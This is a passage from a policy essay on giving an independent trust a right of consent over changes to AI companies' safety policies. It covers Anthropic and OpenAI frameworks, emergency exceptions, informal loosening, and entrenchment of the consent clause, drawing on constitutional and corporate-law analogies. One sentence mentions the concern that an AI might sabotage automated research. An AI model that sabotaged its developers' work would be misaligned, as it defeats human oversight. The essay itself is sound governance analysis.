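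A trust wouldn't create this kind of deadlock by refusing to consent to a policy change, because the directors could all still agree and the business could continue under the old policy. A split between directors elected by the trust and directors elected by the founders would be closer to one, but the trust could probably end it by filling a vacant seat or replacing a director. A custodian's job is also to keep the business going, which is a bad basis for deciding how strict a safety policy should be.

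### Tie-breaking at Anthropic

Before Anthropic listed its shares, its CEO had a tie-breaking vote on the board. In October, loops reported that this applied only if the CEO was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, and it is unclear whether that charter kept the tie-breaking vote. Without one, a tied proposal fails under Delaware's ordinary rules, and the old policy stays.

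The tie-breaking rule matters most when one of the trust's four board seats is empty. If each of the trust's directors again has a 90% chance of opposing a loosening that the other three directors want, all three in office oppose it 73% of the time (0.9³), and the board ties. The loosening then passes 27% of the time if a tie means rejection, and every time if the CEO breaks ties in its favour.

A CEO's casting vote is particularly hard to defend for safety policy, because the CEO is one of the two people who propose changes. Excluding these changes from the casting vote would be simple. Filling the empty seat quickly would also help, but according to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so a dispute over a candidate could leave that seat vacant for longer.

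Lichtenberg explained that the founders' joint share follows the public vote when the founders can't form a majority. If the public votes 70% in favour, the founders' share is also counted as 70% in favour, and so is the final result. This prevents a deadlock without giving any one founder the last word. It can also discourage compromise, since founders who expect the public to side with them could gain by blocking a majority among the seven founders.

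This rule covers shareholder votes, so it doesn't decide changes to the safety policy. Adapting it for a divided trust would mean choosing whose votes the trust should follow. Public shareholders would be a bad choice, because most of them have money at stake and know little about the tests. Technical staff voting by secret ballot would be better informed, though many of them own shares too. There were four trustees in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus, and with that number a two–two split is quite possible. If the trustees split over a proposal to loosen the policy, the safer rule is to treat the tie as a refusal.

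### Emergency exceptions

A veto can do harm when a decision is urgent. Suppose attackers are using a software flaw to shut down hospitals, and an AI company has an unreleased model that could help repair it. The safety policy requires four weeks of outside testing before anyone outside the company can use the model. A temporary exception might save lives, but the trustees can't meet to approve one until next week.

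In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said it could envisage a substantial loosening in much more extreme circumstances, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. It said it would act only in consultation with governments, but it set no time limit. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is a poor model for an emergency rule, because a careless rival could stay in the market for years.

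An emergency exception should apply only in narrow circumstances, such as when it would probably reduce serious harm to people outside the company. Lost revenue or a rival's release shouldn't qualify. In the hospital case, the rule might let the CEO and one trustee jointly give selected security teams access for 14 days. Managers would have to inform the other trustees within 24 hours and record which safeguards they had suspended. A majority of the trustees could end the exception early.

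The rule for the fifteenth day of an exception is at least as important. The US National Emergencies Act lets a president renew an emergency each year, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly votes to extend it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60% of the members. The old text of a safety policy should likewise return automatically unless the trust gives its ordinary consent to a longer exception.

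The company also has to stop managers from declaring a new exception as soon as the last one ends. Managers who declared 14-day exceptions with a day between them could suspend the rule for 93% of the year. Requiring full consent for a second exception on the same grounds would prevent this.

Some actions have effects that continue past any deadline set for the exception. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall the copies. Even limited access can be hard to withdraw if hospitals come to depend on the model. Ending the exception would then have some of the same effect as an automatic halt, and trustees might accept a much looser policy to avoid that. The exception should therefore exclude steps that the company can't reverse, and before managers grant access, they should show how they would withdraw it.

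A trust could also reduce the need for exceptions by keeping three of its five trustees on call. They would form a majority, so they could give or refuse ordinary consent within a day or two without suspending the rule.

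## Which changes should need consent

Requiring consent to amendments protects the wording of a safety policy, but managers can often change what the policy does without changing the wording. They can reinterpret a term, waive a requirement, raise the score at which a test result counts as dangerous, move a promise into another document, or stop enforcing a rule. A company that gives its trust a veto therefore has to decide which of these steps count as changes.

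### Changing a policy without amending it

Some terms in Anthropic's policy leave a lot of room for interpretation by the Responsible Scaling Officer. One threshold for automated AI research, for example, depends on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled and whether it is "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. People at the company had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if progress was steady overall but would have been much slower without AI tools. In July 2026 Anthropic amended the policy to say that it would not, which let outsiders read and criticise the answer. The officer could probably have given the same answer in an internal memo, and would have had more reason to do so if the amendment had needed the trust's consent.

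Managers can also change the tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines dangerous capabilities in words, but staff first screen models with automated tests, using warning scores they chose in advance. The framework doesn't list these scores. If staff raise the warning score on a test of biological knowledge from 60% to 75%, a model that scores 70% may no longer get closer study, even though the framework hasn't changed. Anthropic's board used to approve tests in advance, but the company ended this in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. That is a good reason not to make trustees vote on every test, but the change took an important choice away from the board.

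OpenAI's framework left an even larger choice open. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. It had not done so by 7 August, when it decided that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company kept many Astra workloads paused but continued some training and testing under new security requirements. On 28 August it restarted a large paused training run, and on 1 September it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

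Whether the work in August complied with the framework depends on whether a model that "may" be Critical triggers the halt and whether requirements outside the framework count as specified safeguards. OpenAI's managers were the first to judge both questions. They seem to have been fairly cautious, and a complete halt would also have stopped safety research on the model. But less careful managers could have filled the same gap with weaker safeguards, and no one could have vetoed that choice because the framework would not have been amended.

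A company can also move a promise to a document that is easier to change. Anthropic's roadmap contains "public goals" that the company says are not hard commitments. The policy requires a roadmap but not any particular goal in it, so managers can drop a goal without amending the policy. They must discuss such changes in the next risk report, and the company says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. In April 2025, OpenAI took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and left it to other rules, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. OpenAI's May 2026 framework covers manipulation again and describes the company's approach to it as "exploratory".

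Finally, managers can leave a rule in the policy without enforcing it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover substantive outcomes, so it could confirm that the right person had made a judgement call but not that the call was reasonable. Trustees could fill part of this gap if the officer sent them a list of the year's important judgement calls.

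### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its own requirements. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

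Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is a safeguard, because it would expose the company to criticism, but the other conditions are weaker. The more danger a careless rival has already created, the easier it is to argue that OpenAI would add little to it. On the scale used earlier, if the rival's safeguards stood at 30, OpenAI could lower its own from 70 to 31 and still be more protective. If every developer had the same clause, the others could all end up just above the least careful one.

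The clause still seems to be in force as of December 2026. OpenAI's online summary of the framework included it in June. The company's newer framework has no such clause, but it doesn't appear to have replaced the older one yet.

Under the framework, the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes the final decision on safeguards, although the board may reverse it. A committee that could only veto amendments would have no say when managers used the clause, because using it would not change the text. The committee would also need the right to consent to each use. Anthropic already has a similar rule for risk reports that rely on comparisons with competitors.

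### Anthropic's change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of its models. Until then, the only insiders the standard had expressly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called this "a minor revision, amending a footnote". Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under the standard.

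Anthropic gave its reasons in its change log. The biological and chemical threats that the standard addresses involve many people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal a model. Its main worry about automated AI research was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

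This is a serious argument, but it has a gap, because one employee who stole a model and posted it online would give large numbers of people an unguarded copy. The timing also raises the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and so changed it just before it applied. No public evidence confirms this or rules it out. In the company's favour, Anthropic said it had adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed them.

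Because this was a formal amendment, a trust with a veto over every amendment could have asked whether the company met the old standard and withheld consent until it got an answer. If the veto covered only important amendments, the trust might never have seen the footnote.

### Whether strict rules push change elsewhere

A constitution can come to work differently while its text stays the same, which constitutional scholars call informal amendment. Some argue that strict amendment rules cause this, because people who can't change the text try to change how officials interpret it instead. If so, a new veto over changes to a safety policy would lead the company to make some of those changes by reinterpreting the policy, without the consent the veto was meant to require.

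One Japanese government tried both routes. Japan's constitution renounces war and has not been amended since it took effect in 1947. An amendment needs two thirds of each house of parliament and a majority in a referendum. In 2013 the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed lowering the parliamentary requirement to a simple majority, but backed away after wide opposition. For decades, the office that advises the cabinet on legal questions had said that the constitution forbade using force to defend an ally under attack. That August Abe chose a diplomat who favoured a broader reading of the constitution to lead the office, and in July 2014 the cabinet announced that Japan could use such force in some circumstances.

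Courts can have a similar effect. Australian referendums repeatedly failed to give the national government more power over employment. But in 2006 the High Court ruled, by five judges to two, that the government's power over corporations allowed a sweeping national workplace law. The legal scholar David Strauss gives an American example in *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* (2001). In 1924 Congress proposed an amendment that would have let it ban child labour. Too few states ratified the amendment, but in 1941 the Supreme Court upheld a national law against child labour.

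These cases are good evidence that informal change can replace a blocked amendment, but much weaker evidence that strict rules cause more informal change. Strauss himself thinks that constitutional change in established democracies mostly happens by routes other than amendment, whether or not anyone amends the text. Germany amends its constitution often, and its constitutional court still develops the meaning of the text. Lutz compared amendment rates in the 1990s and inferred that constitutions that lasted a long time with few amendments must have changed informally. He didn't count the informal changes, so his data can't test the idea. Scholars also tend to write about informal changes that succeeded, because there is no landmark judgment to study when a strict rule stops a change altogether.

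The effect may well be stronger in an AI company than in a country. Judges in Australia and the United States don't work for the government that wants the change. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer works for the company and is one of the two people who propose amendments. That arrangement is closer to the Japanese case.

### Four triggers

Delaware's courts have dealt with a similar problem involving preferred shareholders, who often have a right to vote on charter amendments that would harm them. In 1989 the Court of Chancery held that one class of Warner Communications shareholders had no such vote, because a merger, rather than an amendment, would change their rights. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court held that preferred shareholders did have a vote, because Avatex's charter covered harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".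 A safety policy could likewise require consent to a change made "by amendment, interpretation, waiver or otherwise". The company would still have to choose which changes the clause covers.

The rule could require consent for every change. From 1965 to 2013, the US Voting Rights Act required certain states and counties to get federal approval for any change to their voting rules, even moving a polling station. The Justice Department handled thousands of changes a year and objected to very few. A trust would have far less to read than the department did, and nobody would have to argue about which changes were important. But the rule would also delay changes that tighten the policy, and it would become unworkable if it covered every test and interpretation.

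One option is to require consent for **material changes**. OpenAI uses this trigger to decide which updates its safety committee sees, but doesn't define "material", and companies tend to think their own changes are small. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time the company reached ASL-3. In March 2025, the company recorded that it was dropping a commitment of this kind and said a general promise to re-evaluate its thresholds was more practical. When a reporter asked about the original promise that May, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A stricter definition would count a change as material if it could alter any decision about a model the company has or plans to build in the next year. The May 2025 footnote would have met that test,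 because it changed which thieves Anthropic had to guard against.

**Listed clauses.** The policy can list which clauses need consent to change, as large corporate loan agreements often do. Under those agreements, a majority of lenders can change most terms, but changing a few, such as the interest rate, requires the consent of every lender affected. The list may omit a change that matters. In 2020 the mattress maker Serta Simmons and a majority of its lenders put new debt, including the majority's own exchanged loans, ahead of the other lenders' claims. The loan agreement didn't list this loss of priority as a change that needed everyone's consent. An appeal court ruled against the exchange in December 2024, but based its ruling on a different clause.

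Requiring consent **only for loosening** lets a company tighten its policy at once and protects the rules that matter to the trust. But a board that can tighten alone and needs consent to loosen again may not tighten at all, because it can't be sure of reversing a mistake. Managers might then prefer to keep some measures out of the policy, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future AI. To avoid this, the company could allow trial rules that expire after, say, a year unless the board makes them permanent. Letting one expire would not count as loosening, provided the board had announced the date at the start.

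### One revision under each trigger

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, made five changes that point in different directions. The table assumes the listed clauses are those on capability thresholds, security, commitments to delay, and outside review.

| Change in Version 3.4 | Direction | Every change | Material changes | Listed clauses | Loosening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
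| AI research threshold not met if overall progress is steady or slowing | Looser, or a clarification | Consent | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | Looser | Consent | Arguable | No consent | Consent |
| Risk reports may leave out the last 30 days before publication | Slightly looser | Consent | Probably no consent | No consent | Consent |
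| Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version | Stricter | Consent | Probably no consent | No consent | No consent |
| Different outside reviewers may each read part of a report | Unclear | Consent | Arguable | Consent | Depends on who classifies it |

The 30-day gap can matter, even though it looks like the least important of the looser changes. OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra was at the Critical level to releasing it in 27 days. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so its reports would probably not miss something that large. Still, the trustees are better placed to decide whether to allow the gap than managers who want to reduce their own work.

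The fifth change is harder to classify. Splitting a report between specialists may improve the review of each part, but then nobody outside the company sees how the parts fit together. One could also consider the whole revision balanced, because the new duty to disclose redactions makes up for fewer employees seeing everything.

American voting law has tried both ways of handling such trade-offs. In *Georgia v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a state could offset a loss of districts where Black voters could elect their preferred candidates with gains in districts where they had some influence. Congress rejected that approach in 2006 and made any reduction in voters' ability to elect their preferred candidates grounds for refusing a change. For a safety policy, the stricter approach should determine which revisions go to the trust, so that the trustees review any revision that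 loosens even one risk area. They can then take the more flexible approach and approve the revision if its gains elsewhere are larger.

Managers shouldn't have the final say on whether a change loosens the policy, since they wrote the proposal and want it to pass. Anthropic's policy has a better rule for redactions. Some risk reports need outside review if they are heavily redacted, and any one of the officer, the CEO, the board and the trust can decide that they are. If a company used the same rule for loosening, managers would send the trust every amendment and waiver, and any interpretation that could alter a decision about a model, and say how they classified each one. The trustees would have ten days to reclassify it.

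Suppose managers label 30% of loosenings as harmless and the trustees miss one in five of those. Then 6% of loosenings would escape a vote, compared with 30% if managers classified changes alone. The trustees might also put some harmless changes to a vote. At worst they would do this with every change, which for formal amendments would have meant five votes in 2026.

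## Protecting the consent procedure from being changed by one body

A body loses its right of consent if the clause that creates the right is deleted. If that clause is in the safety policy and the board alone can amend the policy, the board can delete the clause at one meeting and loosen the policy at the next. The trust could object to the looser policy but could no longer block it.

Anthropic's board could remove two vetoes held by the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' agreement. The vetoes cover the choice of outside reviewers and risk reports that rely on comparisons with rivals. Both come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board only has to consult the trust before amending that policy.

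A gap like this can stay unused for a long time. New Zealand's parliament can change a few rules in the Electoral Act, including the voting age, only with the votes of 75% of its members or a referendum, but a simple majority could repeal the section that sets this requirement. Parliament has left the gap alone since 1956, mostly because the main parties would regard using it as illegitimate. An AI company has no opposition party to punish a board that uses such a gap.

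### Applying the rule to itself

The usual remedy is to make the consent clause cover changes to itself, which lawyers call double entrenchment. The nine-term clause outlined earlier has no such term, so it needs a tenth:

10. **Changes to this clause.** Any change to this clause, or to the trust's powers under it, needs the trust's consent, whether or not it loosens the policy.

Without the last few words, a board that needed consent only to loosen safety rules could argue that deleting a procedural clause doesn't loosen any.

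A case from the Australian state of New South Wales tested this remedy. In 1929 the state's parliament passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish the upper house or to repeal the law itself. After Labor won the next election, both houses passed one bill to repeal the protection and another to abolish the upper house, and the government planned to enact both without a referendum. Arthur Trethowan and other members of the upper house sued. Australia's High Court ruled for them in 1931 by three judges to two, and the Privy Council agreed the following year. Voters rejected abolishing the upper house in 1961, and it still exists.

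The protection held because a British statute of 1865, which New South Wales could not change, required colonial parliaments to follow whatever "manner and form" the law in force prescribed for changing their own constitutions. A company's board likewise cannot change corporation law, which a legislature writes.

If a procedure doesn't exclude changes to itself, one body can use it to weaken another body's check, as the House of Commons did in Britain. The Parliament Act 1911 let the Commons pass most bills without the House of Lords, once the Lords had refused them in three sessions over at least two years. In 1949 the Commons used that procedure to shorten the delay to two sessions over one year, although the Lords objected. In 2004 it used the shorter procedure to ban hunting with dogs.

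In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), supporters of hunting argued that the Commons could not use a limited power to enlarge that power. Nine judges unanimously disagreed. The 1911 Act excluded bills to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years but not bills to change the procedure, and the judges refused to add that exception.

Several of the judges also discussed whether the Commons could bypass the five-year limit by first deleting the exclusion and then extending the parliament. Most of them thought not, but Lord Bingham, the senior judge, disagreed. An AI company shouldn't leave such a question to a court. If its policy lets managers act without the trust, for example through the emergency exception described earlier, the policy should bar them from using that power to change the exception or the consent clause.

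The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that a rule could authorise its own replacement. His example, in a 1969 paper, was section 88 of Denmark's constitution, which sets the procedure for amendments. If Denmark used section 88 to replace section 88 with an easier procedure, the new rule would be valid only because the old one authorised it. But the two rules would contradict each other about how to amend the constitution, and a valid argument cannot have a conclusion that contradicts its premises. Ross concluded that there must be an unwritten rule behind section 88, requiring people to obey section 88 until a successor is chosen under it.

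The main reply comes from H. L. A. Hart, who answered an earlier version of the argument in 1964. He said that the old rule applies until the change and the new one applies afterwards, so they never conflict. This seems right, and companies need only make sure that a new procedure specifies which version governs proposals already under way.

### Where to put the rule

The table lists several kinds of document in which a company can put a consent rule, starting with the easiest to change. It applies to a Delaware company, and the last column is for a rule that gives Anthropic's trust a right of consent.

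| Where the rule is | Who can normally change it | Could Anthropic's board or founders remove it without the trustees? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Board | Yes, the board alone |
| Board resolution | Any later board majority | Yes, the board alone |
| Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the board | Probably, since the founders have 50.1% of the general vote |
| Contract with the trust | The company and the trust | Not by amendment, but the company could break it |
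| Charter | Board and shareholders, plus any class of stock whose special rights would suffer | Together, unless the rule is a special right of the trust's share |
| Trust deed | Whoever the deed names | Depends on the deed |

The order of the last three is debatable. A contract with the trust is harder to change than an ordinary charter clause, because the trust must agree. But Delaware doesn't enforce such a contract if it conflicts with the charter, so the board and the founders might override it by amending the charter. A trust deed may be the hardest document to change, but it governs the trustees and can't by itself require the company to ask for their consent. The safest arrangement is probably a charter clause that attaches the consent right to the trust's share, together with a trust deed that the company and its shareholders can't easily rewrite.

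If a company's charter requires a larger vote than Delaware law does, section 242(b)(4) of the state's corporation law requires the same larger vote to remove that requirement. Suppose Anthropic's charter required six of its seven directors to approve any loosening of the safety policy. The board would also need six votes to propose deleting the rule, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have to agree. The section covers votes by directors and shareholders, so a clause requiring an outside evaluator's consent would need its own express protection.

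### ICANN and the Oversight Board

ICANN, a California nonprofit, coordinates the internet's domain names. When the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN's work in 2016, the groups that make internet policy gained new powers over ICANN's board. They wanted to be sure the board couldn't take those powers back, so ICANN made some of its bylaws "fundamental". Two thirds of the directors can change an ordinary bylaw unless these groups reject the change. A fundamental bylaw, including the one that sets the rule for amending fundamental bylaws, changes only if three quarters of the directors vote for the change and the groups approve it.

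The community consists of five groups, which represent governments, ordinary internet users and the organisations that run domain names and network addresses. It approves a change if at least three groups support it and no more than one objects. Suppose an interest has an independent 20% chance of capturing each group, as in the earlier examples. If every honest group objects to a bad change, the interest must capture four groups to get it approved, and the chance of that is 0.7%. To block a good change, it needs to capture only two, which has a 26% chance. With three separate vetoes, the chances were 0.8% for approving a bad change and 49% for blocking a good one. ICANN's rule therefore protects about as well against bad changes, while making it roughly half as likely that the interest can block good ones. If honest groups abstain instead of objecting, the interest may need to capture only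 three groups to get a bad change approved, which raises the chance from 0.7% to 5.8%.

The community first approved a change to a fundamental bylaw in 2017. The change moved certain complaints from one board committee to another. Nobody seriously opposed it, but it still took months and required a public forum. A company could avoid such delays by protecting only the consent clause and the few rules it depends on.

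No single body can amend the charter of Facebook's Oversight Board. An amendment needs a majority of the trustees who manage the board's money, a majority of the board's members, and the agreement of Meta, Facebook's parent company.

The charter protects the board's existence and procedures, but not the content rules it applies. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. It didn't need the board's consent for either step, though the board later criticised it for acting hastily. A consent clause for an AI company would be just as narrow if managers could avoid it in the ways described earlier.

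The Oversight Board's trust also shows that an irrevocable trust can be changed. "Irrevocable" means that the founder can't simply cancel the trust, but it doesn't determine who can amend it. The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026) describes the trust as irrevocable, yet the parties restated the agreement in June 2025 and amended it again that December. They had removed one section entirely in an earlier deed, also published by the Oversight Board (2023).

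### Routes for changing Anthropic's trust

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, described three ways to change it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees. The same routes applied to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company.

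AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* lists the charter's thresholds for the shareholders' route. Series A in the table is the stock from Anthropic's first large funding round. The shareholders could meet either the combined test or the single test.

| Period | Combined test | Single test |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | Majorities of the founders' voting stock, of Series A and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of all votes |
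| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | 85% of all votes |

Changing these parts of the charter also required approval from 75% of the board. The board then had five seats, so four directors had to agree, and any two elected by the trust could block the change. But AI Lab Watch pointed out that this protected only the charter, and that shareholders might be able to act through the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

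AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Morley and colleagues defended the shareholders' power to override the trustees as a failsafe. This defense has some merit because the trustees choose their own successors, and without an override nobody could correct a captured trust. But shareholders have the most to gain from a looser safety policy, so a court or a public official with no shares would be a better holder of that power.

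The effect of a percentage threshold also depends on who has votes, which a company can change by issuing new stock. If the 85% test applied to today's general vote, the founders, with 50.1%, would need about 70% of the remaining votes to pass it, and nobody could pass it without them. Amazon and Google would have no say because their stakes of 14.6% and 13.4% are in non-voting stock, as Zinner notes. The votes may also be less independent than they appear from a list of shareholders. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charities.

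Anthropic's September 2026 charter was stricter. loops found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. New South Wales used the same kind of self-protecting rule. Anthropic replaced that charter when it listed its shares in November. If the new charter kept the rule, the founders can't use their 50.1% to convert the trust's share.

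Whoever can rewrite the trust agreement may still be able to get round the consent procedure, because they can decide who the trustees are and so who gives the trust's consent. Rijo reported that Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements publicly on 26 October 2026. As explained earlier, the founders can overrule the trustees if enough employees agree, so that power would limit any new right of consent given to the trust.

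Each extra route makes a rule easier to remove, even if every route is demanding. Suppose one route requires agreement from the board and the trust, and another requires it from the founders and the employees. If an interest group has an independent 20% chance of capturing each of the four, it has a 4% chance of controlling any given route and about a 7.8% chance (1 − 0.96²) of controlling at least one.

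A delay would make the override less tempting. Section 88 of Denmark's constitution requires parliament to pass an amendment, hold a general election, pass the amendment again, and then put it to a referendum. Anthropic could let an override take effect only a year after the founders and employees voted for it, with the trust keeping its powers until then. Managers could not then use the override to release a model due next month, but it could still end a captured trust's control after a year.

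### Ways around a protected clause

A company can weaken a trust without amending its rules, most simply by influencing who joins it. Anthropic has said that the trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company, but Zinner, describing the final prospectus, mentions only advance notice to the board's nominating committee. If notice has replaced consultation, the company has less formal influence than before. The number of seats also needs protection, because otherwise the company could add seats and fill them with its supporters, as Queensland's government did with its upper house.

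Empty seats also make capture easier. Suppose an interest has an independent 20% chance of capturing each trustee. Its chance of capturing a majority is 5.8% with five trustees and 10.4% with three. Anthropic's trust has been down to three trustees. According to a 2024 comment on a forum copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust had not replaced two trustees who left in December 2023 and April 2024. There is no evidence that anyone left the seats empty on purpose, but a deadline would remove the opportunity to do so. If the trustees hadn't filled a seat within 90 days, an outsider named in the trust agreement could fill it.

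Cutting the trustees' budget is harder to prevent, because it can leave them without staff or advisers even though they can still vote. The agreement that Morley and colleagues described lets the trustees request any resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but Anthropic may refuse if the cost would be clearly unreasonable. Anthropic therefore makes the first judgment about how much to spend on its own oversight. ICANN's community can reject the board's proposed budget, and a caretaker budget then applies until the community and the board agree. A trust could have a similar fallback, such as the previous year's budget adjusted for inflation.

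Lawsuits could also put pressure on the trustees. Morley and colleagues explained that Anthropic, and groups of shareholders with large enough and long enough holdings, could go to court to enforce the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch first raised the concern that this would let them subvert the trust. The forum version added that someone independent had called it a normal feature of Delaware law that matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. That is reassuring about frivolous suits, but shareholders can still sue trustees who they think are too strict, while the people a safety policy protects, as explained earlier, probably can't sue trustees who are too lenient.

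The most drastic way to avoid a consent clause is to move the business. The clause binds a particular company, so if Anthropic transferred its models and staff to a new company with its own safety policy, the trust would keep all its rights, but over a company that no longer had either. Delaware requires a shareholder vote before a company sells substantially all its assets, but the founders could win that vote. A smaller step, such as training only the newest models in a joint venture, might not need a vote.

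OpenAI has already moved its business once, in 2019, when the nonprofit created a for-profit company and most of its staff moved there. The nonprofit kept control because the new company's terms gave it control, and it could have lost control under different terms.

According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's earlier charter required the company to tell the trust five days before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. Five days is enough time to call a board meeting but not to examine a complicated deal. ICANN's rule is stronger because its community must approve any sale of substantially all its assets.

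A company can also change the law that governs it by moving its legal home, as Tesla did in 2024 when it left Delaware for Texas. The new state might not protect supermajority rules as Delaware does. The consent clause should therefore cover mergers, asset sales and changes of legal home as well as amendments. It should also bar the company from transferring a model's weights until the recipient has accepted the same safety policy and right of consent.
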